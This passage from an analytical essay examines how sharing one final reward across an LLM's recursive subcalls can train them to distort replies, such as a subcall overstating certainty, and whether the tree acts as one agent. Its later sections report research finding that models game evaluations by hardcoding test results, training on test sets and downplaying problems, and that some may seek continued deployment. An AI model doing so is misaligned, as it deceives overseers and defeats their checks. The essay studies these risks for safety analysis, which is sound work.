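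*Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026), a report on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes a larger example of training only the root. In its Agent Swarm, an orchestrator creates helpers and gives them subtasks to work on in parallel. During training, the helpers are frozen copies from earlier checkpoints. Training treats their replies as observations, like web search results, rather than as outputs to improve, so only the root's term remains in the gradient above.

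The reward for the orchestrator has three parts:

r = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf

The Kimi Team trains the orchestrator on a reward with three parts. The first encourages it to create helpers, because otherwise it tends to do everything itself. The second rewards finished subtasks, because an orchestrator rewarded only for creating helpers will create lots of them with nothing sensible to do. The third is the quality of the final result. Over the course of training, the team reduces the weights on the first two parts, λ₁ and λ₂, to zero, so by the end the reward depends only on the final result.

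The team froze the helpers because assigning credit is difficult and training everything together is unstable. They note that whether the final answer is right or wrong doesn't show how well each helper did. This is the same noise as in the calculation above, and it would affect many helpers in Agent Swarm, for which Chenchen Zhang cites a reported maximum of 100.

Compared with a single agent, Agent Swarm still raised the score for finding the right items on broad search tasks from 72.8 to 79.0 per cent and cut the time taken by a factor of up to 4.5. The comparison doesn't measure how much freezing the helpers hurt performance, if at all, but it shows that a developer can get useful delegation without rewarding the helpers for the final answer.

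Some developers do the reverse, training the helper and freezing its caller. *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025), a survey, describes two such search agents. The reward for one, s3, is a frozen model's accuracy with the documents s3 found minus its accuracy with documents from a simple search. In its second stage of training, the other, QAgent, gets a reward only if a frozen model answers correctly from the documents QAgent retrieved. These helpers aren't copies of their callers, but the first premise fully applies to them because each system has only one helper, its documents matter a great deal, and nothing else is learning at the same time.

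### A worker rewarded for the organiser's answer

*The Era of Agentic Organization* (Chi, Dong and colleagues, Microsoft Research, 2025) describes AsyncThink, the closest published match to the assumed condition. One model serves as both organiser and worker. The organiser reads the problem, writes sub-queries for workers and continues reasoning while they work. When it requests a result, the software adds the worker's reply to the organiser's text. A worker receives only general instructions and its sub-query.

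The reward for an attempt is

R = R_A + λ · R_η

where R_A measures the accuracy of the final answer and R_η is a smaller bonus for keeping the workers busy in parallel. If the organiser makes a formatting error, such as requesting a result that no worker was asked for, the attempt gets a fixed penalty score instead. Chi and colleagues compare the attempts at each problem to get one advantage per attempt, and give that advantage to every token that either role wrote. They leave a worker's reply out of the organiser's own training signal, since the organiser only received it.

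Training therefore counts each token once, under the node that wrote it, and applies the same multiplier to every token in the tree. A worker can answer its sub-query perfectly and still be penalised because the organiser got a tag wrong. It can also be rewarded because the organiser distributed the work well, whether or not its own reply was right.

Chi and colleagues tested AsyncThink on a harder version of the countdown number game, in which a model must find four different ways to combine given numbers into a target. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 64 problems at a time, with 32 attempts at each. AsyncThink found all four solutions in 89.0 per cent of the test problems, compared with 68.6 and 70.5 per cent for two baselines that reasoned without delegating.

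Reinforcement learning was essential to this. After fine-tuning on the format alone, the model solved none of the problems in full. But it is hard to tell how much of the learning happened in the workers rather than the organiser, because Chi and colleagues report no version with frozen workers. In the versions they do report, removing the parallelism bonus lowered the score to 85.3, and removing the fine-tuning on format lowered it to 64.8.

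Chi and colleagues also used small trees. Only one worker could run at a time in the countdown experiments, and at most three in the mathematics experiments. Workers couldn't call workers of their own, which they leave to future work. With few nodes, each reply is likely to matter more to the outcome, so the signal problem is much milder than in a tree with sixty leaves. If 32 attempts at a problem are split evenly between two kinds of reply, and about half of the attempts pass, the difference between the two pass rates has a standard error of about 0.18. A single batch of attempts is therefore enough to detect a large effect, but not a small one.

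Context-Folding is a looser match. An agent branches off to do a subtask and keeps only a summary when it returns, but inside the branch it can still see everything that came before. *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2025) trains the main thread and the branches together, and adds a per-token reward to the advantage to guide when the agent branches and returns. Two tokens in the same attempt can therefore have different multipliers, unlike under a purely shared reward.

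| System | What training updates | Basis of the update | Root reward reaches subcalls? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLM-Qwen3-8B | Root only | Imitation of a larger model | No |
| Agent Swarm | Root only | Final result, with temporary bonuses | No |
| s3 and QAgent | Search helper only | Accuracy of a frozen caller | Yes |
| AsyncThink | Organiser and workers | One shared advantage | Yes, with a parallelism bonus |
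| Context-Folding | Main thread and branches | Advantage with a token-level reward added | In part |

### How common a shared reward is

In Chenchen Zhang's survey, 51 of the 84 collected works have a label for the kind of reward they use. Ten of those are labelled "shared", while the largest group, "hybrid", has fifteen. The collection is hand-picked and runs only to May 2026, and Zhang warns against reading the counts as shares of the whole field. The "shared" label is also broader than the condition assumed here, since it doesn't require the agents to be copies of one model or the model to build the tree itself.

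On this evidence, giving every node the same reward is an established technique, but only a minority use it. AsyncThink shows that it can work, at least with one layer of workers, while the Kimi Team avoided it for practical reasons that would get stronger in a deeper tree. Developers who score nodes separately may still use the root reward for some of them. For example, *Recursive Agent Optimization* allows the root's success to replace a node's own score when nobody can check the subtask.

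The most widely used systems, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, both run several agents on one job. According to Chenchen Zhang, neither company has publicly disclosed whether it uses reinforcement learning to train that coordination. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the agents were ever rewarded for a shared result.

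## What a subcall learns when it is rewarded for the final answer

The second step of the argument is that if a developer trains every subcall on the root reward, training will favour replies for their effect on the final answer, even where a different reply would do the subtask better. Researchers in hierarchical reinforcement learning, where a robot or program splits a long job into subtasks, encountered this conflict long before language models and have exact terms for it.

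### Two doors to the same goal

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 2000) describes a robot that must get from a room with two doors to a goal in the next room. A programmer has divided the job into two subtasks, leaving the first room and then going to the goal. The robot loses 1 point for each step.

Take a version of this layout with simple numbers:

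| Door | Steps to leave the room | Steps from there to the goal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| Far | 5 | 4 | 9 |

If the programmer scores only the first subtask, the robot gets −3 for using the near door and −5 for the far door, so it learns to use the near door. If the score covers the whole journey, the robot gets −12 for the near door and −9 for the far door, so it learns to use the far door. It can learn this without ever seeing the second room, as long as the goal stays in the same place, because it keeps getting better scores when it uses the far door.

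The near-door robot has reached what Dietterich calls a recursive optimum, in which each subtask's policy is the best for that subtask, given how the subtasks below it behave. The far-door robot has reached the hierarchical optimum, the highest total reward any policy can earn within the programmer's division into subtasks. A bad division can rule out a still better policy. A subcall that answers its question as well as possible, whoever asked it, behaves as it would in a recursive optimum. A shared reward pushes it towards the hierarchical optimum.

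Dietterich aimed for the recursive optimum because it lets a programmer solve each subtask without reference to the larger job and reuse the solution elsewhere. In his main example, a taxi learns once how to drive to a given location, then uses that skill both to fetch a passenger and to deliver one.

The drawback is an occasional detour, and a carelessly defined subtask can cause an endless loop. Suppose the second subtask counts as finished when the robot either reaches the goal or leaves the second room. A door is closer than the goal from most squares in that room, so the robot walks back out, starts the first subtask again, and repeats this loop forever, even though it completes every subtask it attempts.

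A programmer can make the best local choice match the best choice overall by adding the value of what comes next to the local score. If the robot loses 9 points for finishing at the near door and 4 for finishing at the far one, the local totals become −12 and −9, the same as for the whole journey. Only the difference between the two penalties matters, so any bonus of more than 2 points for the far door would also lead the robot to choose it.

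But to set that bonus, the programmer has to know how the rest of the task will go after the subtask ends. Dietterich describes an earlier method by Dean and Lin that starts with guesses and keeps revising them. It reaches the hierarchical optimum, but it can take as long as solving the whole problem without subtasks. In practice, Dietterich used a cruder rule that treats all acceptable endings as equally good and heavily penalizes the others.

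### A clause with even odds

A subcall finishes by writing a reply, so its possible replies correspond to the doors. Suppose the root asks a child for the probability that an unclear clause lets the supplier terminate the contract. If the supplier has this right in exactly half of the contracts worded like this one, an honest child reports 0.5.

This time the developer also gives the root some credit for saying that it can't tell. The root earns 0.3 for that, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The root is cautious and answers only if the child's number is close to 0 or 1.

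If the child reports 0.5, the root abstains and the tree earns 0.3. If the child reports 1.0, the root tells the lawyer that the supplier can terminate. This is right half the time, so the tree earns 0.5 on average. Say the child starts out giving the two reports equally often. The average reward is then 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.4, and the average advantages are

- honest report: 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1
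- overstated report: 0.5 − 0.4 = +0.1

So the shared reward trains the child to express certainty it doesn't have. A difference of 0.2 is also large enough for the child to learn this fairly quickly.

Now suppose the developer scores the child separately, with 1 minus the squared error of its report. The correct value is 1 if the clause does permit termination and 0 if it doesn't. A report of 0.5 is off by 0.5 in both cases, so it always scores 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. A report of 1.0 scores 1 half the time and 0 half the time, an average of 0.5. The average over both reports is 0.625, which gives

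- honest report: 0.75 − 0.625 = +0.125
- overstated report: 0.5 − 0.625 = −0.125

The result doesn't depend on these particular numbers. If the true probability is *p* and the child reports *r*, its expected score is

1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)²

The child controls only the last term, which is smallest when r = p. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule, and *ConfTuner* (2025) uses one to train language models to state their confidence accurately. The caller's habits don't appear in the formula, so training on this score doesn't push the child to adapt to them.

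Under the shared reward, the child's overstatement raises the tree's expected reward. With even odds, answering is worth 0.5 and abstaining only 0.3, so the root would be wrong to abstain, and the child's false report corrects that mistake. If abstaining were worth 0.6, it would be the better choice. The average reward would then be 0.55, and the honest report would have an advantage of +0.05.

The same training would change the child's reports on other clauses too. Abstaining earns 0.3, so the root always does better to choose the likelier answer, which is right at least half the time. A child that learns this will report 1.0 for a clause with a true probability of 0.7 and 0.0 for one with a true probability of 0.2. The child is then making the root's decision instead of giving it an estimate. A person who reads the transcript later can't tell whether the answer was certain or had only a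 50% chance of being right.

A different root reward could remove the problem. Suppose the root has to give the lawyer a probability, the developer scores that probability by squared error, and the root passes on the child's number. The tree then gets 0.75 for the honest report and 0.5 for the overstated one, just as the child would under its own local score. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) makes a similar change for single models, adding a squared-error term to the reward because a reward for correctness alone can encourage guessing. Most checkable tasks don't require a probability, so the developer would have to choose to add that requirement.

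### When the caller learns too

So far only the child has been learning. A shared reward also trains the root, and after a report of 0.5 the root earns more by answering than by abstaining. Let *q* be the probability that the root answers when it reads 0.5. The honest report then earns

0.3(1 − q) + 0.5q = 0.3 + 0.2q

and the overstated report still earns 0.5. The gap between them is 0.2(1 − q). It shrinks as the root becomes less cautious and disappears when q = 1, at which point both reports have an advantage of zero.

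More generally, suppose an honest reply gives the caller everything relevant that the child knows, and the caller makes the best possible use of it. Then no other reply can do better, because the caller could already have chosen any action that reply would lead to. So a false reply can raise the root reward only if the caller would misuse the honest reply or the honest reply leaves something out. Real replies leave out a great deal, because they are meant to save the root from reading forty pages.

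This seriously limits the second premise. A shared reward can lead to distortion but doesn't have to, and if the tree's root is well trained, distortion may not increase the reward at all.

The shared reward doesn't favour honesty at that point either, because the two reports earn the same reward. The child could write 1.0 for a toss-up, or 0.37, or any other number the root has learned to read correctly. The local score still penalises all of these. The habit that remains under a shared reward may depend on whether the child or the root changes first, and because both run on the same weights, each will change while the other learns.

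### Subroutines with one exit or many

The two optima don't always conflict, and a theorem identifies cases where they can't. It concerns recursive Markov decision processes. Etessami and Yannakakis developed these in *Recursive Markov Decision Processes and Recursive Stochastic Games* to analyse programs whose subroutines call one another. Some steps of such a program are random, and a decision-maker controls others. Each subroutine has one or more exits, which stand for the values it might return. A stack records every call still waiting for an answer.

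If the best choice inside a subroutine never depends on the stack, the subroutine can do its job without regard to who called it. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2022), in *Recursive Reinforcement Learning*, prove that such a strategy is available when every subroutine has only one exit. The value of making a call is then a sum:

value of the call = reward earned inside the subroutine + value of continuing from its exit

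The second part is the same whatever the subroutine does, so the decision-maker can ignore it and maximise the first. In a room with a single door, the shortest way to the door is best wherever the goal is. (*Recursive stochastic games with positive rewards* (Etessami, Wojtczak and Yannakakis, 2019) has a similar result for two opposing players.) Dietterich thought nobody had noticed the conflict between the optima before because earlier researchers had worked with subtasks that could end in only one way.

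When a subroutine has several exits, the expected reward afterward depends on which exit it takes. Hahn and colleagues show that one number per exit, the expected reward after leaving that way, captures everything relevant about the stack, however deep it is. Adding the same amount to every number doesn't change which choices are best for the subroutine, as in the example with the doors.

A subroutine that maximizes only its own reward therefore loses at most *d* overall if its exits differ in value by at most *d*. The two doors differ by 5 points, so the near-door robot's loss of 3 is within this limit. In the contract's irrelevant sections, where the wording of a reply hardly matters, the two optima will almost agree.

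But where exits differ a lot, the loss can be as large as possible. Etessami and Yannakakis study programs where the goal is to finish at one particular exit. They show that with just two exits per subroutine, every strategy that ignores both the stack and the program's history can be the worst available.

A language-model tree meets some of the theorem's conditions. The theorem requires every strategy to finish in a finite number of steps on average, which a tree always does if its depth, number of calls and call length are limited. It also requires the objective to be expected total reward, and a single root reward at the end counts as the total.

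The single exit is the condition that fails, because Etessami and Yannakakis treat each different returned value as a separate exit. Even a yes-or-no reply has two exits, and a ten-token reply from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10⁵⁰. Hahn and colleagues compare a subroutine with one exit to a function that returns no value. A subcall like that would be little use to the root, because it would return no information.

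Restricting the reply to a fixed phrase may not be enough. For example, a coding subcall might edit shared files and always return "done". Its caller would still succeed or fail depending on the state of the files, so each state would have to count as a separate exit in the model.

The theorem gives a sufficient condition, and the two optima can agree without it. For example, if a subcall has to quote the exact text of clause 41, an accurate quotation will usually be best for both the subtask and the final answer. *Hi-Agent* (2025), which describes language-model agents that operate phones, gives conditions under which a recursively optimal policy is also the best policy overall. In that proof, though, the policy already picks each subgoal by its expected future return, so its objective accounts for later rewards, unlike the local score for leaving the room.

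The mathematics also allows a strategy to depend on the whole stack, whereas a subcall's behavior can depend only on its prompt. This matters if callers need different things. Suppose that half the time the goal is where it was before, and half the time it is 3 steps from the near door and 8 from the far one. Going through the near door then takes 12 or 6 steps in total, an average of 9, and going through the far door takes 9 or 13, an average of 11. A robot that isn't told where the goal is will learn to use the near door even if its reward covers the whole journey.

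If the robot knows the destination, it can use the far door for the first goal and the near door for the second, and the average falls to 7.5. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) points out that a programmer can recover the hierarchical optimum by passing the relevant facts to the subtask as parameters. Hahn and colleagues' learning algorithm similarly gives each subroutine the exit values as part of its input. They tested it on a simulated computing service in which an interrupt routine could end with or without a higher priority for the task. The algorithm quickly found the best strategy, while ordinary Q-learning, which treated calls and returns like any other step, stayed around a worse one.

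A subcall can learn which results are useful to its callers on average, and it can infer more from the wording of a particular request, although it doesn't receive a list of exit values.

### Experiments on shared goals and messages

The door and clause examples show what a shared reward favours in theory. The closest experiment predates recursive language models by several years. In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) chained two translation models. The first translated a French sentence into English, and the second translated that English into German. The first model's reward was the log-probability that the second assigned to the correct German sentence, so it did not depend directly on the quality of the English.

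They measured both languages with BLEU, a score out of 100 for overlap with a human translation:

| Training after the initial English and German lessons | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Second model only | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both models, rewarded for the German only | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Both, plus a reward for fluent English | 25.05 | 27.66 |
| Both, plus rewards for fluency and for matching a picture | 26.24 | 27.86 |

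When both models learned from the German result, the German improved by about 8 points and the English fell by about 15. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (2020) reports a similar pattern in the same kind of game, with German up by 11.32 points and English down by 10.2.

This gives the premise limited support, because a message chosen for its effect on the next reader stopped meaning what it was supposed to mean. But about three-quarters of the improvement in German was possible with the first model frozen and its English intact. The models that also had to write good English produced better German than the models that didn't. Ruining the English was therefore not the best way to earn the reward, and it seems to have happened during training because nothing prevented it.

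These were small recurrent networks with separate weights, and many of their errors were visibly bad English. An overstated probability is harder to spot, because "1.0" is as fluent as "0.5". Lee and colleagues similarly warn that a reward for fluency constrains only the form of a message, so a model could in principle use the sentence "democracy is a political system" to mean two elephants and a lion. They added the pictures to preserve the meaning. A developer of a recursive tree would need a similar check on what a reply claims.

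Chen, Lin and colleagues ran into the clause problem while designing rewards for teams of language models (*Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards*, 2026). In their task, copies of one model each see part of a table of ratings and have to agree on the best option. The basic reward for a message is how much it raises the listeners' probability of the correct choice, measured in bits. If sharing a rating raises that probability from 1/4 to 1/2 for each of two listeners, each gains one bit, so the message earns two.

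An invented rating could have the same effect. A true rating can also temporarily make the team less likely to choose well, for example when a speaker reveals the best option's one bad rating before anyone has mentioned its good ones. So Chen and colleagues reward only correct statements that the speaker has evidence for, penalize fabrications, and never subtract information value when a supported statement lowers the team's chance of choosing well.

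They compared this scheme with a version that learned only from the team's final result, and tested three models on seven unfamiliar tasks worth 100 points each:

| Model | Before training | Final result only | Message-level rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 352.60 | 363.72 | 384.44 |
| Qwen3-4B | 333.17 | 334.92 | 357.87 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 208.02 | 211.08 | 235.94 |

Training on the final result alone produced gains of 11, 2 and 3 points, compared with 32, 25 and 28 for the message-level rewards. This is consistent with a single final score giving each message only a weak training signal. Chen and colleagues measured how the discussions changed by comparing the message-level models with the untrained ones, so their measures don't show whether the models trained only on results made more things up.

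Nobody seems to have run the clause example on an actual recursive language model. A direct test would train one copy of the tree on the root reward and another with squared-error scores for its subcalls, then compare each copy's reported probabilities with how the clauses turned out. It would also need a version with a frozen root, where the overstatement should be strongest according to the arithmetic.

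## Whether the whole tree is one long-horizon agent

A child that reports on an unclear clause can learn to suit its caller while the caller learns to suit the child. The argument's last two premises extend this from one pair of nodes to the whole tree. The first is that the nodes adapt to one another because they share weights and a payoff. The second is that training that selects them together produces something best described as one agent with the whole tree as its horizon. An exact result in game theory does treat such nodes as one player, but that "player" is much less than an agent with goals, so the result doesn't prove the argument's conclusion.

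### Bridge partners as one forgetful player

The economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed the theory of teams to study organisations whose members share the same goals but have different information. Radner (2018) defines a team as decision-makers with common interests and beliefs who control different decisions and may act on different information. Because team members have no conflicts of interest, the theory can focus on which rule each member should follow, given what that member sees.

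A tree trained on a shared reward fits the definition well. The root decides how to split the contract, and a subcall decides what to write about its section. They read different text but receive the same reward. They also run on the same weights, so they come about as close to having common beliefs as two decision-makers can.

Game theorists go further and count the whole team as a single player. The classic example is bridge, in which North and South are partners against East and West. Partners can't see each other's cards during the bidding and may communicate only through their bids, so they agree in advance on what each bid will mean. An opening bid of two clubs, for instance, often means a very strong hand, regardless of how many clubs it contains. North's habit of bidding this way is useless unless South interprets the bid the same way.

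John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern discussed this case in their 1944 book on game theory. According to *Dynamic Consistency and Imperfect Recall* (Battigalli, 1997), they thought it best to treat North and South as one player with a bad memory. This player looks at North's cards, makes a bid, forgets the cards, and then looks at South's. *A Bridge between Polynomial Optimization and Games with Imperfect Recall* (2020) still models the bidding as a contest between two forgetful players.

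A player who forgets what they knew or did earlier has imperfect recall. The economist Reinhard Selten held that a perfectly rational individual can't have imperfect recall, but he made an exception for teams.

*Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the conversion in full for two opposing teams. It starts from a diagram of every way the game could go, in which decisions that look the same to the person making them form a group. The modeller then gives all of a team's decisions to one coordinator but keeps the groups unchanged, so at each decision the coordinator knows only what the team member would have known. Every plan the team could have followed is now a plan for the coordinator, with the same payoff. The conversion also works in reverse, because any forgetful player becomes a team if each group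 of decisions goes to a different person.

For the contract reader, the coordinator first acts as the root, with the lawyer's question and the table of contents in view. It then acts as the subcall for clause 41, remembering only what is in its prompt, and later as the root again, with the subcall's reply in view. Its payoff is the root reward. This matches the earlier gradient calculation, which treated the tree as one long run with less text in view at each step. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) applies the idea to "highly distributed agents" as well as to teams, which is about as close as this literature comes to a recursive language model.

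Unlike separate calls, the coordinator can toss a coin once and let the result guide all its later decisions. Carminati and colleagues show why this matters against an opponent, using an example in which one partner sees a secret bit, a 0 or a 1, and makes a public announcement. The team wins if the other partner guesses the bit and an eavesdropper doesn't. If the partners have secretly tossed a coin to decide whether the announcement will be true or reversed, the second partner is always right and the eavesdropper can only guess. Without the coin, any announcement that helps the partner also helps the eavesdropper.

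The contract task has no opponent, so some fixed plan does as well as any random one, provided that no two calls receive identical prompts. If two prompts are identical, they don't show which call the model is making. *Imperfect-Recall Games* uses the term absentmindedness for a player who can't recall whether they have been in the same situation before, like the absent-minded driver in Piccione and Rubinstein's *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997).

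The strongest argument that the tree is one agent is a proof that a single forgetful player could have the same options, information and payoffs as the tree. The proof requires no assumption about the model's goals.

### Where joint training can get stuck

The proof covers which plans exist and what they earn. It doesn't guarantee that training will find the plan a sensible coordinator would choose.

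*Simplifying imperfect recall games* (2025) illustrates the one-player view with a team of two, Alice and Bob, who each independently choose a side of their own coin and win or lose together. A similar game with unequal rewards shows what can go wrong in a tree. Suppose the root calls two children to list the payment dates in the two halves of the contract, then merges their lists with code. If both children use format A, the merged list is clean and the reward is 1. If both use format B, the code garbles some dates and the average reward is 0.6. If the formats differ, the merge fails and the reward is 0.

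The children share weights and have very similar prompts, so say each of them chooses A with the same probability *p*. The expected reward is

p² + 0.6(1 − p)²

The slope of this expression is 3.2p − 1.2, which is negative when p is below 0.375 and positive above that. A model that starts at p = 0.3 earns 0.384. It would earn 0.376 at p = 0.4 and 0.424 at p = 0.2, so training moves it towards B.

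The advantages of the individual replies give the same result. A child that chooses A earns 1 only if the other child also chooses A, so at p = 0.3 it earns 0.3 on average. A child that chooses B earns 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 on average. Each training step towards B lowers the average reward for choosing A, so the tree ends up earning 0.6, although anyone choosing for both children would pick A for both and earn 1.

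More children make the starting point matter more. If ten children all have to match, the threshold rises from 0.375 to about 0.486. Whichever format the model happened to prefer before training will then almost always win, even though A is worth much more than B. (Ten children who choose nearly at random also hardly ever match, so training would have very little to go on at first.)

Marschak and Radner pointed out that the best joint plan is always a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no member can do better by changing only their own part. The reverse isn't true, because B in the format example is also a Nash equilibrium. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022), in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, consider games with one common payoff and interchangeable players who all use the same strategy. They prove that if no small change to that shared strategy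 raises the payoff, then no single player can raise it by any change of their own, however large. Training that converges to such a strategy has therefore reached a Nash equilibrium, though not necessarily the best one.

Players count as interchangeable if someone must write one set of instructions for all of them before knowing who will play which role. A developer who trains one set of weights to serve as root, subcall and leaf is in roughly this position. The fit is loose because the theorem lets a strategy treat each situation separately, while changing a network's reply to one prompt also affects its replies to others. Still, this is good support for the third premise. If training settles, each node's replies should roughly suit what the other nodes do.

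Shared weights can also prevent a good division of labour. Emmons and colleagues describe two identical self-driving taxis and two groups of passengers, one going home and the other to work. The team gets a reward of 2 if the taxis serve different groups and 1 if they serve the same one. If both taxis must follow the same strategy, they can do no better than each choosing a group by coin toss, which earns 1.5 on average. A tree can avoid this problem more easily, because the caller can use each child's prompt to assign it a different part of the job.

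A team can even get stuck in a bad convention about when to ask for help. In Battigalli's example, a team can take 3 points and stop, or play on. If it plays on, the first player sees whether a chance event came out left or right, then either stops with 2 points or hands over to the second player, who has to guess the outcome. A correct guess scores 5 for left and 6 for right, and a wrong guess scores nothing.

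With even odds, the best plan is to hand over only after a right, so that the second player knows to guess right. This averages (2 + 6) ÷ 2 = 4 points. But if the first player hands over only after a left and the second always guesses left, they average 3.5, and neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. Similarly, a root that delegates only clauses that turn out to matter could teach its subcalls to treat every clause they receive as important. If the root then started delegating routine clauses too, the tree would do worse until the subcalls adjusted.

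Finding the best joint plan can also take an enormous amount of computation. Carminati and colleagues compress a team's possible plans as far as they can, but in the worst case the result still grows with (b + 1)^(k+1). Here *b* is the largest number of options at any decision, and *k* measures how much the members know that their teammates don't. They prove that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no method can do much better, even for one forgetful player with no opponent. A subcall that writes just ten tokens already has too many options to list. So it's reasonable to expect training to improve the tree's plan, but not to find the best one.

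None of this shows that the tree isn't one agent. An agent can stick with a worse method even when its parts don't have separate goals, because switching would make it perform worse at first. For example, someone who learned to type with two fingers may never switch to ten because she would type more slowly for the first few weeks.

The format trap also depends on the second list being written without sight of the first. If one model wrote both lists in a single window, it would see the first list's format while writing the second and could learn to match it. A would then earn 1 and B would earn 0.6, so training would favour A as long as the model still tried it now and then. In the tree, the root can name a format in both prompts, and the shared reward favours prompts that do. The objection therefore rules out the claim that a tree will behave like an ideal planner, but the tree's nodes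 may still coordinate.

### What training selects for and what the model wants

In Marschak and Radner's theory of teams, the members already share a goal. In a tree, the common payoff is a number that the developer's software uses to adjust the model's weights, and the proof holds whether or not the model has the goal of making that number high.

Alex Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that training an agent with reward usually won't make it pursue reward. In his example, a person trains a robot by pressing a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The button reinforces whatever computations led up to the press, which were about spotting rubbish and picking it up. If the robot later learns what the button does, it has no obvious reason to grab the button, because training has never reinforced computations about it.

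Turner argues that selecting for high reward doesn't have to produce a model whose goal is reward. Evolution selected for reproductive success, but it didn't produce creatures whose main goal is to have as many descendants as possible. Selecting for reward also selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If a robot earns reward only by reaching a particular object, and that object is the only red one around, training selects for reaching red objects as strongly as it selects for earning reward.

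The subcall that read clause 41 might give one answer that quotes the clause accurately, is useful to the root, helps the lawyer and gets a high score. The model would then receive the same training whichever of these was its goal.

The final reward sometimes favors a different report from the one a child aiming only for accuracy would give. In the earlier example with a cautious root, an overstated report earned more than an honest one, so training worked against such a child. But the child that training favored might have had the goal of making the final answer succeed, or it might just have picked up a habit of sounding certain, and the reward would be the same in either case.

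Turner's conclusion is disputed. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on an online forum, the writer gwern considers reward to be the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Turner also grants that an agent could come to want reward if it already made some decisions in order to get it, since training would then reinforce that motive. This is a real possibility for language models, which are trained on a great deal of text about rewards, tests and grades before reinforcement learning begins. Turner hadn't analysed how pretraining would affect his argument when he wrote the essay.

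Redwood Research's more recent *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* treats the possibility as a practical concern. It reports that current models routinely do unintended things to score well, such as writing the expected test results directly into their code, training on the test set, or playing down problems with their work. It describes this behaviour as still somewhat incoherent, but increasingly like that of a model that aims to do well in training and evaluation. Some such models would seek reward, and others would seek whatever leads developers to keep and deploy them.

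The behaviour is well documented, but its cause is less certain. A model that fakes a test result might have a high score as its goal, or it might have learned a shortcut that often worked. Redwood Research calls its own analysis speculative.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* also shows why it would be hard to tell whether the nodes of a tree shared a goal. It counts all the actions that share a reward as one episode, even across several transcripts, so a tree trained on the root reward is a single episode here too. A model that wants a high reward for the episode would treat every node as an ally. A different model might care only about how strongly training reinforces its current action. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, that depends on the return, the total of the rewards that come afterwards, with later ones discounted:

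G_t = r_t + γ · r_(t+1) + γ² · r_(t+2) + ...

With a single final reward and no discount, the return G_t equals the root reward for every action in the tree. A subcall that optimizes for the tree's reward and one that optimizes only for its own return would therefore write the same replies throughout training. Their replies might differ only if the developer changed the training rules, for example by adding a bonus for some replies. The subcall optimizing for its own return would then pursue its bonus even if this lowered the tree's reward.

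Even nodes that sought a shared reward would cooperate only while they shared it. Redwood Research expects that a reward-seeking model would readily report misbehaviour by another copy of itself if reporting earned it a separate reward. A tree of such nodes would be less united than one whose nodes all pursued the same distant outcome in the world. Either kind of tree could have shared weights and a shared reward.

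### Three meanings of "one agent"

Large groups can pursue a goal that their members don't have. Ants that find food leave a scent trail on the way home. Ants on a shorter route finish more trips in the same time, so the scent there builds up faster and more ants follow it. The colony settles on the shorter route although no ant has compared the routes. A firm can also follow a five-year plan that its invoice clerk has never heard of. Training could likewise produce a tree whose subcalls follow useful rules and never consider the lawyer's answer.

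The comparison with ants is imperfect, because an ant couldn't understand the colony's plan even if she saw it. A subcall answering a small question about clause 41 uses the same weights as the root call that planned the whole search. It may therefore be able to work out what its caller is trying to do, especially if the prompt includes the lawyer's question. But this ability doesn't mean it chooses its replies to advance the plan.

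*Team Reasoning, Framing and Cooperation* describes a related distinction from philosophy and economics. In standard game theory, each person asks "What should I do?", while theories of team agency also let people ask "What should we do?" In the format example, a child that expects the other to choose B and asks what it should do will choose B too. If both children know the payoffs and ask what they should do together, they will choose A.

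A shared reward doesn't necessarily train a node to think on behalf of the whole team, and can even discourage it. Once the tree has settled on B, a child that reasons its way to A alone gets no reward, and training makes that choice less likely.

"One agent" can therefore mean at least three things, and the case for them varies a lot.

| Meaning | What it requires | Does the argument establish it? |
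|---|---|---|
| Modelling equivalence: one forgetful player could have the tree's plans and payoffs | A shared reward, and fixed rules for what each node can see and do | Yes, by proof |
| Coordinated behaviour: nodes write what works with the other nodes, even at some cost to their own subtasks | Training that reaches the subcalls, a strong enough signal, and subtasks that sometimes conflict with the final answer | In part |
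| Goals in each node: each call chooses its reply because it wants the tree to succeed | Evidence of why the model writes what it writes | No |

Every shared-reward tree can be modelled as one long-horizon agent, even an untrained tree that answers at random. Here, "horizon" only describes which reward counts. The credit horizon already describes that, so modelling the tree this way can't be further evidence that the subcalls think ahead.

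The prediction that subcalls will coordinate may be wrong. It doesn't apply to the subcalls in systems like Agent Swarm, which freezes its helpers, and coordination should be weak for leaves whose replies hardly affect the result. When the subcalls are trained and their replies matter, the theorem from Emmons and colleagues gives a good reason to expect mutual adaptation. The translation experiment by Lee and colleagues provides some evidence of it. AsyncThink provides little because it lacks a comparison with frozen workers.

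The claim about goals has the least support. The proof does not address goals, Turner's argument is a reason to doubt that goals follow from the reward, and the work on reward-seeking models only makes such goals plausible.

The overall argument doesn't depend on that claim. Its conclusion is that a safety case based on independent, bounded helpers no longer holds, and coordinated behaviour would be enough to end the independence, even if no call in the tree planned it. For example, if the child writes 1.0 for a toss-up because the root responds well to it, a developer who checks the child's replies one at a time can't understand them without knowing about the root.

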